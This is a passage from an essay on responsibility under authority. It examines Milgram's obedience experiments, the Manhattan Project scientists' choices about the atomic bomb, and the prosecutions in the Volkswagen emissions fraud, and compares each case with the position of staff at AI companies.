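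A second reply is that some people refused, but this shows only that those particular people could refuse. The rebel version is better evidence about the people who obeyed. Milgram drew his groups from the same population, and 25 of 40 participants went to the end alone, while only 4 of 40 did so after two other people had stopped. Most of the 25 could presumably have recognized the learner's suffering as a reason to stop, and acted on it, if someone else had stopped first. They differ in this from the soldiers Doris and Murphy describe, whose ability to make moral judgments was supposedly damaged. Many of Milgram's participants already knew that something was wrong and said so.

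Difficulty most plausibly reduces blame without removing it. The philosopher Dana Nelkin defends a general version of this view in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016). It explains why the man who obeyed while trembling seems less bad than the one man who reached 450 volts when he could choose the level himself. Grzyb and Dolinski describe research suggesting that many participants found it hard to refuse because they were afraid of confronting the experimenter. About 11 percent completed the series of shocks in versions where they could stop without a direct clash, compared with about 55 percent where stopping meant a clash. Fear of seeming rude is a real pressure, but it doesn't justify continuing to give someone electric shocks.

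Some participants may have had a better excuse because they trusted an expert. The experimenter assured them that the shocks caused no permanent damage. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports a study in which students watched a film of an obedient participant and ranked possible explanations for his behavior. They ranked the experimenter's expertise and his right to give instructions almost equally high. Someone who obeys because he trusts an expert has the excuse of ignorance, not pressure, and that excuse is only as good as his reasons for trusting the expert. One participant stopped at 255 volts and rejected the assurance, saying, "Yes, but I know what shocks do to you. I'm an electrical engineer". Senior AI researchers are often in his position, since they may understand the danger at least as well as the person reassuring them.

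The obedient teachers in Milgram's baseline version are also harder to excuse because, although they had no rank, they could end the shocks by stopping. An engineer usually can't stop a model's training by refusing to help, so she has a better claim than those teachers that her part made little difference, even if the pressure on her was no greater.

### A job held for years

Milgram thought the speed of the experiment helped explain why people obeyed. The conflict began within minutes, in a closed room, and the teacher could not discuss it with anyone. An employee normally has months to think, and can ask colleagues, read the evidence and change her mind overnight, so pressure excuses her less than it excuses the teacher. The exception is a sudden demand, such as a director telling an engineer at six in the evening that a model will go out the next morning without its final test.

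Milgram's participants risked nothing by refusing, whereas an employee may lose her income, her shares or her right to live in the country. The experiments don't show whether having more time makes up for having more to lose. Participants could also only press the switch or stop, while an engineer can object in writing, ask for an outside opinion or move to another team. She can therefore do something useful without resigning, which leaves her less excuse for doing nothing.

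Milgram's volunteers did not know what the experiment involved when they came, but an employee chooses her company and chooses again each month to stay. People who strongly disapprove of a company tend either not to apply or to leave early. If nobody on a team objects to a risky release, the reason may be only that the people who would have objected are not there, so the lack of objections does not show that the pressure was too strong for an ordinary person to resist.

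Milgram's participants thought they were hurting a man in the next room, and they were less willing to do it when he was closer. The people a future AI model might harm are strangers, and the harm may never happen. By analogy, we would expect AI staff to find it easy to carry on, and they have a reason to distrust that ease. But the experiments did not measure how people respond to a small chance of a very large disaster, so they don't show how many engineers would carry on or how hard it would be for them to stop.

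### Believing in the project

The discussion so far assumes that people obey reluctantly, but some psychologists think many of Milgram's participants were closer to volunteers for a cause. In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who pooled the results) and Joanne Smith argue that people harm others when they identify with a leader's goals and try to advance them. On this account, called "engaged followership", participants went on because they believed in science and thought the experimenter represented it.

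Critics of the traditional view find some support in the experimenter's set replies. The second, "The experiment requires that you continue", appealed to the project, and the fourth was a direct order. The critics point out that the first three often worked, while people who heard the fourth refused. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth reply contradicted a promise that participants could leave whenever they wished.

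They also cite stronger evidence against the account, a recent study in which researchers presented the experiment as a commercial marketing test and obedience was as high as when participants thought they were helping science. Committed followers should need less prompting, and should not sweat and tremble as they work. Participants may also have praised science afterwards to protect their self-esteem. Most likely, people obeyed for a mixture of reasons, including belief in the project.

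That possibility matters for AI companies because many of their staff believe in the project. Suppose an engineer thinks his company must stay ahead of less careful rivals, so he helps release a model after a cut to its safety testing. Like the Farben managers in Judge Hebert's dissent, he can't plead pressure, since he wanted what the company wanted.

He may have a different defense. If he is right that the release makes people safer, he is justified, and if he is wrong but had good evidence, he may be excused. So the important question is how he came to his belief and whether he would notice if it were false. His salary, friendships and self-respect may all depend on it, so he has reason to check it more carefully than a belief he could easily give up. He could start by asking what the company would have to do before he concluded that it was no longer the careful one.

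Sincerity alone would not excuse an engineer. In *War Crimes* (2019), Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale argue that soldiers who think their crimes are justified can still be blameworthy, because their actions express disregard for their victims. This argument is weaker against an engineer who believes he is protecting the public, and so gives some weight to the people at risk, than against one who has come to think only about whether his company will win.

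Belief in a mission can also make people refuse. On the followership account, participants weighed loyalty to the experimenter against sympathy for the learner. Staff who joined a company to protect the public have a reason to side with the public if the company abandons its precautions. Their commitment helps the company only while they think it is still pursuing the mission, so an executive who wants them to accept a shorter test has an incentive to say the mission requires it. Staff should then ask for the evidence, which Milgram's participants had no time to do.

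## The Manhattan Project: what its scientists and workers knew and did

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs had joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to make the bomb, because they feared that Nazi Germany would make one first. They had years to ask for evidence that this fear was justified. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb program, but nearly all of them kept working. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between about 110,000 and 210,000 people, depending on the estimate.

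The project's scientists and workers need an excuse only if the project did something wrong, which historians still dispute. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that the shock of the bomb would save many times more lives than the bomb would take, as Gest recounts in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November 1945 without the bomb, according to Byers's *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002). Bombing the cities and continuing to build the bomb once the German threat had gone are also separate acts, and someone might think either or both were wrong.

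### Need to know

The project had four main sites. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked out how to run a reactor and make plutonium. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State produced the uranium and plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. General Leslie Groves ran all of it from September 1942.

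The government committee that took over uranium research in 1940 required compartmentalization before Groves did, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Groves made it the organizing principle of the whole project. He wrote in his memoir, which the blog Isegoria (2025) quotes, that each member understood his own part in the effort, "and nothing more".

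Badge colors showed how much a person could know. Construction workers and lower-level engineers usually wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required, while leading scientists wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. The Nuclear Museum reports that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and that nobody could travel between sites without the general's permission. The main exception was within Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings because people could not solve the hardest problems without talking to one another.

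Secrecy had military purposes, such as preventing sabotage and keeping Germany from speeding up its own work. It also limited dissent, since only people who knew about the bomb could object to it.

### The plant workers

Most of the project's tens of thousands of workers were in the lowest category. On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Oak Ridge's local newspaper described how workers there had seen huge quantities of material going into the plants and nothing coming out. Workers who did not know what the plants made could not object to it. They also had no authority, and anyone who quit would have lost a wartime wage and probably a home in an Army-controlled town.

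The heads of the companies that employed them knew much more. On 1 June 1945 executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide met the committee advising on atomic policy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. DuPont had built Hanford and was running it, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge.

Not knowing what they were making almost completely excuses the plant workers. They knew they were doing secret war work, so they accepted some risk that the product would be terrible. But during a war against Germany and Japan, they could reasonably assume that the work served a legitimate purpose, and they had no lawful way to find out more, so they were not willfully blind. Their ignorance also increases the responsibility of the officials and executives who imposed it, because those people made a decision about taking part that the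 workers never had the chance to make.

Workers could no longer claim ignorance after 6 August 1945, when the government announced what the plants were for. Those who kept making plutonium at Hanford did so knowingly and need some other defense, although many would have said they were proud of the work.

More people understood the project than the Army claimed. The Oak Ridge newspaper told residents that hardly anyone had understood it. Howard Gest, then a young chemist there, calls this a "ridiculous mythology". His group had separated a radioactive form of barium that Los Alamos needed to test how the bomb would detonate. The site's scientists had also formed an association to discuss what atomic weapons would mean.

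### Joseph Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, reached Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944. He had hesitated for months before starting work on the bomb. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled telling himself in 1939 that making such weapons was not a scientist's job, but then worrying that German scientists might have fewer scruples. He decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

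He tells the rest in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985. In March 1944 he was at dinner with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, when Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russian soldiers were then dying every day to tie down the German army, and Rotblat felt he was betraying an ally. Later that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project and asked to leave.

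The date matters because it shows how much his colleagues could have known. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), Rotblat says that Chadwick told him in October 1944. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised, because he thought the first real knowledge came from a later intelligence mission called Alsos. Rotblat insisted on October and said that most of his colleagues did not know. A writer in The New York Review of Books, who had discussed it with him, links his decision to the evidence that Alsos found at Strasbourg in late 1944. In either account, he acted on news that few other scientists at Los Alamos had.

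Security officers produced a file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though on a private matter and with Chadwick's permission. The file contained invented conversations, with dates that he could disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books article, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

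Rotblat was a respected physicist with no say over strategy, and his leaving did not delay the bomb. He could return to university work in Britain, so he risked less by leaving than a young American, who could have been drafted. Even so, he faced an accusation that could have ruined him. He may have been the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. The order to keep quiet also took away most of the influence he might have had. Milgram's participants were far more likely to stop after seeing two peers refuse, but nobody at Los Alamos could see that a colleague had refused.

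### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. From conversations before and long after he resigned, he concluded that the most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to speak up after the war. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

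Curiosity explains why people stayed but does little to excuse them. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, written in July 1945, the physicist Edward Teller said he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me" and had no hope of clearing his conscience. Waiting for the test was also a poor plan, because the Army bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the test on 16 July. Fear for a career at most reduces the blame. Only the belief that the bomb would save lives could justify staying, and only if the person had examined that belief. Richard Feynman, one of the younger physicists, later said with regret that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

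A few physicists refused at the start. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team in 1943. She was living in neutral Sweden, so refusing did not endanger her, but she gave up a chance to leave a laboratory where she was unhappy. Rotblat's teacher in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, told him in 1939 that he would not do such work himself, but declined to advise him either way. Isidor Rabi declined to become Oppenheimer's deputy and stayed with radar research, though he visited Los Alamos as an adviser. These cases show that an established physicist could refuse, but not that everyone should have, since in 1943 the Allies still had reason to fear a German bomb.

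Rotblat did not claim to be better than those who stayed. Forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### The Franck Report

Organized objections began in Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their work. They had more time and distance to reconsider than their colleagues elsewhere, as Arms Control Wonk notes in *The Franck Report* (2011). On 11 June 1945, a committee of seven led by the Nobel laureate James Franck sent the government a long memorandum. The committee included the physicist Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction and had done much to start the American bomb effort.

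*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because other countries understood the basic physics. A larger stockpile would not protect it either, since an enemy could still destroy its cities in a surprise attack. Only an international agreement could protect it, and a country that had used the bomb without warning would struggle to win other countries' trust. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the other Allied nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb, provided that those nations and the American public agreed.

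The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an international agreement impossible. It argued that if a nuclear arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start, because the longer other countries relied on guesswork, the greater the American lead would be.

Some of the Franck Report's predictions were good. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The report was weaker on Japan. It expressed doubt that the first bombs would break the country's will to fight, and Japan announced its surrender six days after Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed.

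The report also rejects part of the cog defense. It says that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that the danger had become too great for that. Yet its signatories did not propose stopping the work, and none of them resigned over it. They had high standing and understood the danger as well as anyone alive, but they used their influence only to argue about how the government should use the bomb. Speaking up in this way did them little harm at the time. The Army censored several passages of the report, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) notes that the text first appeared in print in May 1946.

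### The scientists who advised on use

Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, which heard from the company executives, to advise on atomic policy. The four members of its scientific panel were Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Compton passed the Franck Report to Stimson with a covering note that, according to Byers, wrongly claimed the report had overlooked some considerations.

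On 16 June the panel replied with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that scientists disagreed and summarized both sides fairly. It could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand. Finally, it said that scientists had no special competence to solve political and military problems.

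The panel's four members had the highest rank of all the scientists and the best access to those in power. They knew that Germany had surrendered, but it is less clear what they could have changed. The Interim Committee had already agreed on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible, and Byers says historians believe President Truman made his decision that day. The panel gave its advice later, and the committee endorsed it on 21 June, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. But the committee consulted scientists only through the panel, so the panel's advice was a good opportunity to reopen the question.

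Dissent was possible at that level. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, opposed using the bomb without warning. He left his post on 1 July and told Truman in person that there was no need to invade Japan. So a scientist on the panel who privately agreed with Franck could not have claimed that it was too dangerous to refuse to endorse the attack. But nothing suggests that any of the four agreed with him, and someone who gives honest but mistaken advice is less to blame than someone who hides a doubt.

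### The Chicago poll

In July, at Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels organized a poll of the Chicago scientists. Eight section chiefs showed the questions to their groups, whose members put their choices in envelopes. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
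|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then give a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
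| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's administration, added the first two rows and reported that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. A magazine later added the second and third rows and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are right, because the 69 people in the second row could be counted either way when the ballot gave no target for the "military demonstration." Only 15 percent chose what the government was about to do. But just 19 of the 150 wanted to rule out military use in that war, so it is a mistake to describe the Chicago scientists as opponents of the bomb.

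### The Szilard petition

Szilard wanted the scientists to object on moral grounds and to sign their names. The first version of his petition, dated 3 July, asked the President not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), and he softened it to win more. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed it.

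Of the 70 signers, eleven had "Junior" in their job titles and nine were research assistants. There was also a technician, a woman employed to do calculations, and two soldiers from the Army's technical detachment. Junior scientists like these knew they were helping to make a bomb but knew less about the argument over its use. John Simpson, a young physicist who signed, recalled not knowing that Franck and Szilard were already discussing the same questions. He and his friends held seminars despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. None of the signers could have stopped the bomb alone, but together they produced the project's largest written objection.

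In a cover letter of 4 July 1945, Szilard gave his colleagues a reason to sign his petition that also answers two parts of the cog defense. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes and rejected the excuse that protest would have been useless, even though Germans who protested risked their lives and liberty. The scientists, he added, risked only the displeasure of their superiors. His comparison is a little unfair, since the petition accepted that the bomb might be justified in some circumstances, as the Nazi crimes could not be. But he was right that a person can have a reason to object even if the objection will probably fail.

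Szilard underestimated the consequences, however. Few of the signers were able to continue in weapons work after the war, and many could not get security clearance, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), although others no longer wanted such jobs. Two later lists, kept next to the petition in the Army's files, sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. Groves looked for evidence of wrongdoing by Szilard but found none he could use. Szilard's fame gave him some protection that the junior signers lacked.

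At Oak Ridge, Gest counted 67 signatures, including his own, on a separate text that asked for a demonstration. The Army stopped the petition from circulating there on the grounds that it revealed how close the bomb was to completion. At Los Alamos, Teller decided not to circulate the petition. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having given in. His letter of July 1945 is less flattering to him than this later account. According to Restricted Data's *Martian perspectives* (2012), he sometimes falsely claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima.

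Truman never saw the petition. Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send it through official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton. It went from Compton to Nichols to Groves and reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Stimson and Truman were away. An assistant put it in the secret file. In a 1946 memorandum, the War Department explained that the proper authorities had already settled the matter and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel. The government kept the petition secret until 1958. It probably would not have changed Truman's mind, and Gest thinks the momentum was too great by then. But an organization that invites staff to use official channels, and then lets their objection stop there, can hardly blame them for having used those channels.

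### Three excuses after the German threat had gone

The risk that Germany would build a bomb first was a good reason to join the project. That risk no longer existed after the autumn of 1944, although a scientist who had not heard the news could still sincerely believe in it until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. Byers notes that scientists also commonly knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet few at Los Alamos asked whether to go on.

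Groves had no difficulty with continuing after Germany's defeat. According to his record of a conversation in March 1945, that defeat would end the race but not the need to continue, and abandoning the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. A planning committee had discussed Japanese targets as early as May 1943. The scientists who thought they were deterring Hitler had therefore misunderstood what their leaders were preparing to do, and secrecy helped keep them from finding out.

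People can justifiably stay in a job after their first reason for taking it has lapsed, if they have found another good one. But in this case the first reason, deterring Hitler, required the Allies only to possess a bomb, while the new one, shocking Japan into surrendering, required them to explode one, probably over a city. Someone who moved from the first reason to the second without noticing the difference had agreed to something much graver than they had signed up for.

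"Use is for politicians" is an argument from role morality, and it has some force in a democracy at war. The scientists knew little about Japan's military position, and nobody had elected them. In its official account of the project, published in August 1945, the government wrote that "such questions should be debated by the people" and their representatives, as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *General Summary* records. But before Hiroshima the public did not know the question existed, and Stimson had formed the Interim Committee without telling Congress. Szilard argued that this secrecy increased the scientists' responsibility, because nobody else outside the government was in a position to object. The excuse is particularly weak in Oppenheimer's case, because within weeks of signing the panel's advice to use the bomb, he discouraged Teller from circulating a petition against its use.

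The third excuse, that the work was nearly finished, was not true when Rotblat left. According to him, the Los Alamos scientists were still struggling in 1944 with the basic design of the plutonium bomb, which used explosives to squeeze a metal core evenly from all sides. If a dozen of the specialists working on that problem had left with him, they might have delayed the bomb by months. By July 1945 the work was nearly finished, and one more resignation would have changed nothing. But that is mainly a reason to object early, and it has no bearing on whether to drop the finished bomb on a city.

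### How far the comparison with AI holds

A scientist at Los Alamos worked for an elected government in a declared war, under secrecy laws, and officers read his mail. An AI engineer works for a private company. She can resign and usually explain why, although a contract may restrict what she says, so she has less excuse for silence than Rotblat had. She also has less reason to defer to her employer, because a chief executive cannot claim to decide on behalf of the public, as a wartime president can.

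Ordinary staff at AI companies can rarely claim, as the plant workers could, that they didn't know what they were making. Even at companies that restrict information internally, staff know what kind of product they are building. Many are more like the junior scientists in Chicago, who understood the product but heard little of the debate among those in charge.

The comparison is weakest on knowledge of the harm. The bomb killed people by working as its designers intended, and after the test in July 1945 they had measured how powerful it was. An AI model that caused a catastrophe would be acting against its builders' wishes, and experts disagree about whether that will ever happen. So an AI engineer who keeps working is at most taking a risk with other people's lives, while a physicist who kept working after May 1945 was helping to prepare a deliberate attack.

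Pointing to a rival is a stronger defense for AI companies than it was for the physicists at the end of the project, because the companies' competitors exist and keep releasing models. Rotblat knew what fact would end his reason for staying, and he left when he learned it was true. An AI engineer who works on a dangerous technology because of a rival could name such a fact in advance, perhaps that the rival had fallen a year behind or had agreed to the same safety tests. If she can't think of one, the rival is probably not her real reason.

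## The Volkswagen emissions fraud: engineers punished alongside managers

Some of Volkswagen's engineers and managers broke the law, unlike the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos and were never prosecuted. Courts in two countries have spent ten years deciding whom to punish and how severely. The defendants worked for an ordinary company in peacetime and could have refused or resigned without risking their lives, so their situation resembles that of AI staff more closely than the situation of the defendants in the wartime trials does.

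### What the software did

American regulators test a new car's pollution by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a sequence of speeds published in advance. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. They realized that the engine could not meet the limits and still satisfy customers, so they turned to software that recognized the published sequence. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where emissions sometimes reached 40 times the limit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the engineer James Liang. Under American law, such software is a defeat device. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would not certify a car that had one, and Volkswagen could not sell a car in the United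 States without a certificate.

When engineers first objected in 2006, a manager insisted on the device and told those present, in substance, "not to get caught", according to Autocar's summary of the facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. Engineers objected again in 2007, and their superiors overruled them again. The US Department of Justice's *Fifth Superseding Indictment* (2018) alleges that Jens Hadler, the head of engine development, approved the project after a contentious meeting that October, knowing that the cars could pass only by cheating. No American court has tried that allegation, but the objections that Volkswagen admitted make it hard for anyone on the project to claim that the wrong was difficult to see.

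### The engineer: James Liang

Liang had worked in Volkswagen's diesel department since 1983. The company assigned him to calibrate the software to recognize the American tests, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. In 2008 he moved to California with the title "Leader of Diesel Competence". When American customers began making more warranty claims for emissions parts, some of his colleagues attributed this to the cars staying in test mode too long, and he helped refine the software so that they would leave it sooner. In 2014 independent researchers found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and Liang joined discussions about how to answer the regulators without revealing why. He knew about the fraud from the beginning, but the plea agreement does not identify him as the person who decided on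 it.

Liang pleaded guilty in September 2016 to a conspiracy charge with a maximum sentence of five years. At his sentencing, his lawyer said that Liang had "blindly executed a crime because of a misguided loyalty to his employer" (The Wall Street Journal, *VW Engineer Is Sentenced*, 2017). The lawyer added that Liang was not the mastermind and had followed orders to keep his job and support his family (Los Angeles Times, *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case*, 2017).

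Prosecutors agreed that Liang was not the mastermind, and they attributed to him reasoning very close to the cog defense. In court papers that Bloomberg (2017) quotes, they wrote that he had thought of himself as "merely an engineer whose job it was to present practical solutions" and had reassured himself that others in the company were responsible for deciding whether ethics mattered.

The judge, Sean Cox, did not accept loyalty as much of an excuse. He called Liang a "key enabler" of the fraud and "too loyal" to Volkswagen, according to carsales. He also thought Liang had stayed for the money. Liang earned about a quarter of a million dollars a year, and the company paid the rent on his five-bedroom house. Cox said Liang "didn't want to walk away from this lifestyle" and that walking away would have been the right thing to do, according to The Truth About Cars' *Former Volkswagen Diesel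 Engineer Headed to the Big House* (2017). The defense had asked for home detention, and prosecutors for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Cox imposed 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, and said he had taken Liang's cooperation into account. Liang appealed that October, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*.

Cox was right that loyalty explains why Liang took part but doesn't show that he had no choice. The claim that he had little influence is stronger. If he had refused to calibrate the software, Volkswagen could probably have found another engineer, since it had already overruled people who objected. But in March 2007 he sat in meetings with the EPA and California's air regulator while his colleagues described the emissions system in detail and left out the software. He could have told the regulators himself, and because the EPA would not certify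 a car with a defeat device, that would probably have stopped the plan before any of the cars went on sale. An employee with little power inside a company can still have a large effect by telling a regulator that has a clear rule to enforce.

### The manager: Oliver Schmidt

Schmidt ran Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in Michigan from 2012 until early 2015 and then worked at headquarters for Heinz-Jakob Neusser, one of the company's most senior engineers. He first learned of the defeat device in the summer of 2015, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. That August, on management's instructions, he met regulators twice to seek approval for more diesel cars and hid the reason for the high emissions. American authorities arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017, before a flight to Germany.

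Schmidt pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, and Cox sentenced him to 84 months in prison and a $400,000 penalty. Acting on instructions did not help him. Cox told him that he had seen the cover-up as an "opportunity to shine" and to climb the corporate ladder (Fortune, 2017). About 50 people wrote letters supporting him, but Cox wanted the sentence to deter others (Fortune, 2018).

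Schmidt received more than twice Liang's sentence, although he had known about the fraud for a few months and Liang had known for about nine years. Schmidt's higher rank probably explains some of the difference. But he also pleaded guilty to two offenses, while Liang pleaded guilty to one, and he admitted obstructing justice, while Liang began helping the government immediately.

### The four men convicted in Braunschweig

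In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. The judges found that they had knowingly taken part in the manipulation, according to *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany* (Goytia, 2025). Hadler received the heaviest sentence, four and a half years, which was more than prosecutors had sought for any of the four. The former head of drive electronics, whom German media call Hanno J., received two years and seven months, and Neusser received a suspended sentence of one year and three months (AFP, *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'*, 2025). A former head of department also received a suspended sentence.

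Three of the men had asked for acquittal. The four describe themselves as sacrificed pawns, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*, and have appealed. The verdicts were still not final in November 2026.

That is an odd complaint from men of their rank. Neusser had sat on the management board of the Volkswagen brand and supervised about 10,000 people. But he reported directly to the group's chief executive, who has not faced a full trial on the same charges.

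### The two chief executives

Rupert Stadler ran Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary whose engineers had built a similar device for larger engines. In 2023 a Munich court convicted him of fraud for letting Audi, after the scandal broke, keep selling cars that he had reason to suspect. He confessed as part of a deal that kept him out of prison, with a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, and he had to pay €1.1 million. The verdict is final.

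Martin Winterkorn led the Volkswagen group from 2007 until he resigned in September 2015. According to NTD's *Ex-volkswagen CEO Winterkorn Charged in US Over Diesel Scandal*, American prosecutors charged him in 2018, alleging that colleagues told him of the cheating in May 2014 and July 2015 and that he agreed to continue it. Winterkorn said on resigning that he knew of no wrongdoing on his part, and he denied all criminal responsibility when his German trial opened. The court halted the trial after a few days because of his health, and later found him unfit to stand trial. He is presumed innocent, and dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, from November 2026, reports that nobody knows whether the trial will resume.

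### Did punishment follow rank?

The table runs roughly from the lowest rank to the highest.

| Person | Post | Knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | Diesel engineer | Admitted knowing from about 2006 | 40 months in prison |
| Schmidt | Head of a US office | Admitted knowing from summer 2015 | 84 months in prison |
| Hanno J. | Head of drive electronics | Court found that he knew | 31 months in prison, under appeal |
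| Hadler | Head of engine development | Court found that he knew | 54 months in prison, under appeal |
| Neusser | Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | Court found that he knew | 15 months suspended, under appeal |
| Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Confessed, for the period after the scandal broke | 21 months suspended, final |
| Winterkorn | Chief executive of the group | Denies knowing | No verdict |

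Punishment rose with rank only as far as Hadler, in the middle of the company, and became lighter above him. That isn't necessarily unfair to Hadler, because Neusser joined Volkswagen in 2011, years after the decision to cheat, and a court should punish people for what they did rather than for their titles. Liang's position is harder to justify. He will have received a longer sentence than Neusser, who was far above him, mainly because an American judge sentenced Liang and a German court sentenced Neusser.

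The lowest-ranking staff did not bear most of the punishment either. Most of the people American prosecutors charged were managers, as were all four defendants in the first Braunschweig trial.

### Why the top is harder to reach

Engineers can be easier to prosecute than chief executives, partly because their calibration files and emails show what they knew. Liang had emailed colleagues in Germany and the United States between 2012 and 2015 to further the conspiracy, according to CleanTechnica (2016). A chief executive hears about a problem in a briefing, so prosecutors have to prove what he was told and whether he understood it. Volkswagen also admitted to obstructing justice because employees had destroyed documents, and the loss of those documents could have protected people of any rank.

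Witnesses can also shield one another. The presiding judge in Braunschweig said that some had deliberately given false or inaccurate evidence, partly because they had been involved themselves, and that one had shamelessly lied to the court. According to dpa-AFX, the trials have led to more than 30 proceedings for false testimony.

Geography also mattered. Liang lived in California and Schmidt was caught at an American airport, while most of the others stayed in Germany, which was unlikely to extradite them. Trials of senior people are also slow. The last large Braunschweig case, against six former managers and staff in leading positions, opened in November 2026 on charges that date from 2021, with hearings scheduled until December 2028. Delay is not always a tactic, since Winterkorn's illness appears to be real, but it favors defendants who have the means to wait.

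### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the danger that blame will fall on people too low in an organization. She compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the operator nearest to the accident, who may have had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organization behind it. The Uber safety driver in Arizona is a likely example.

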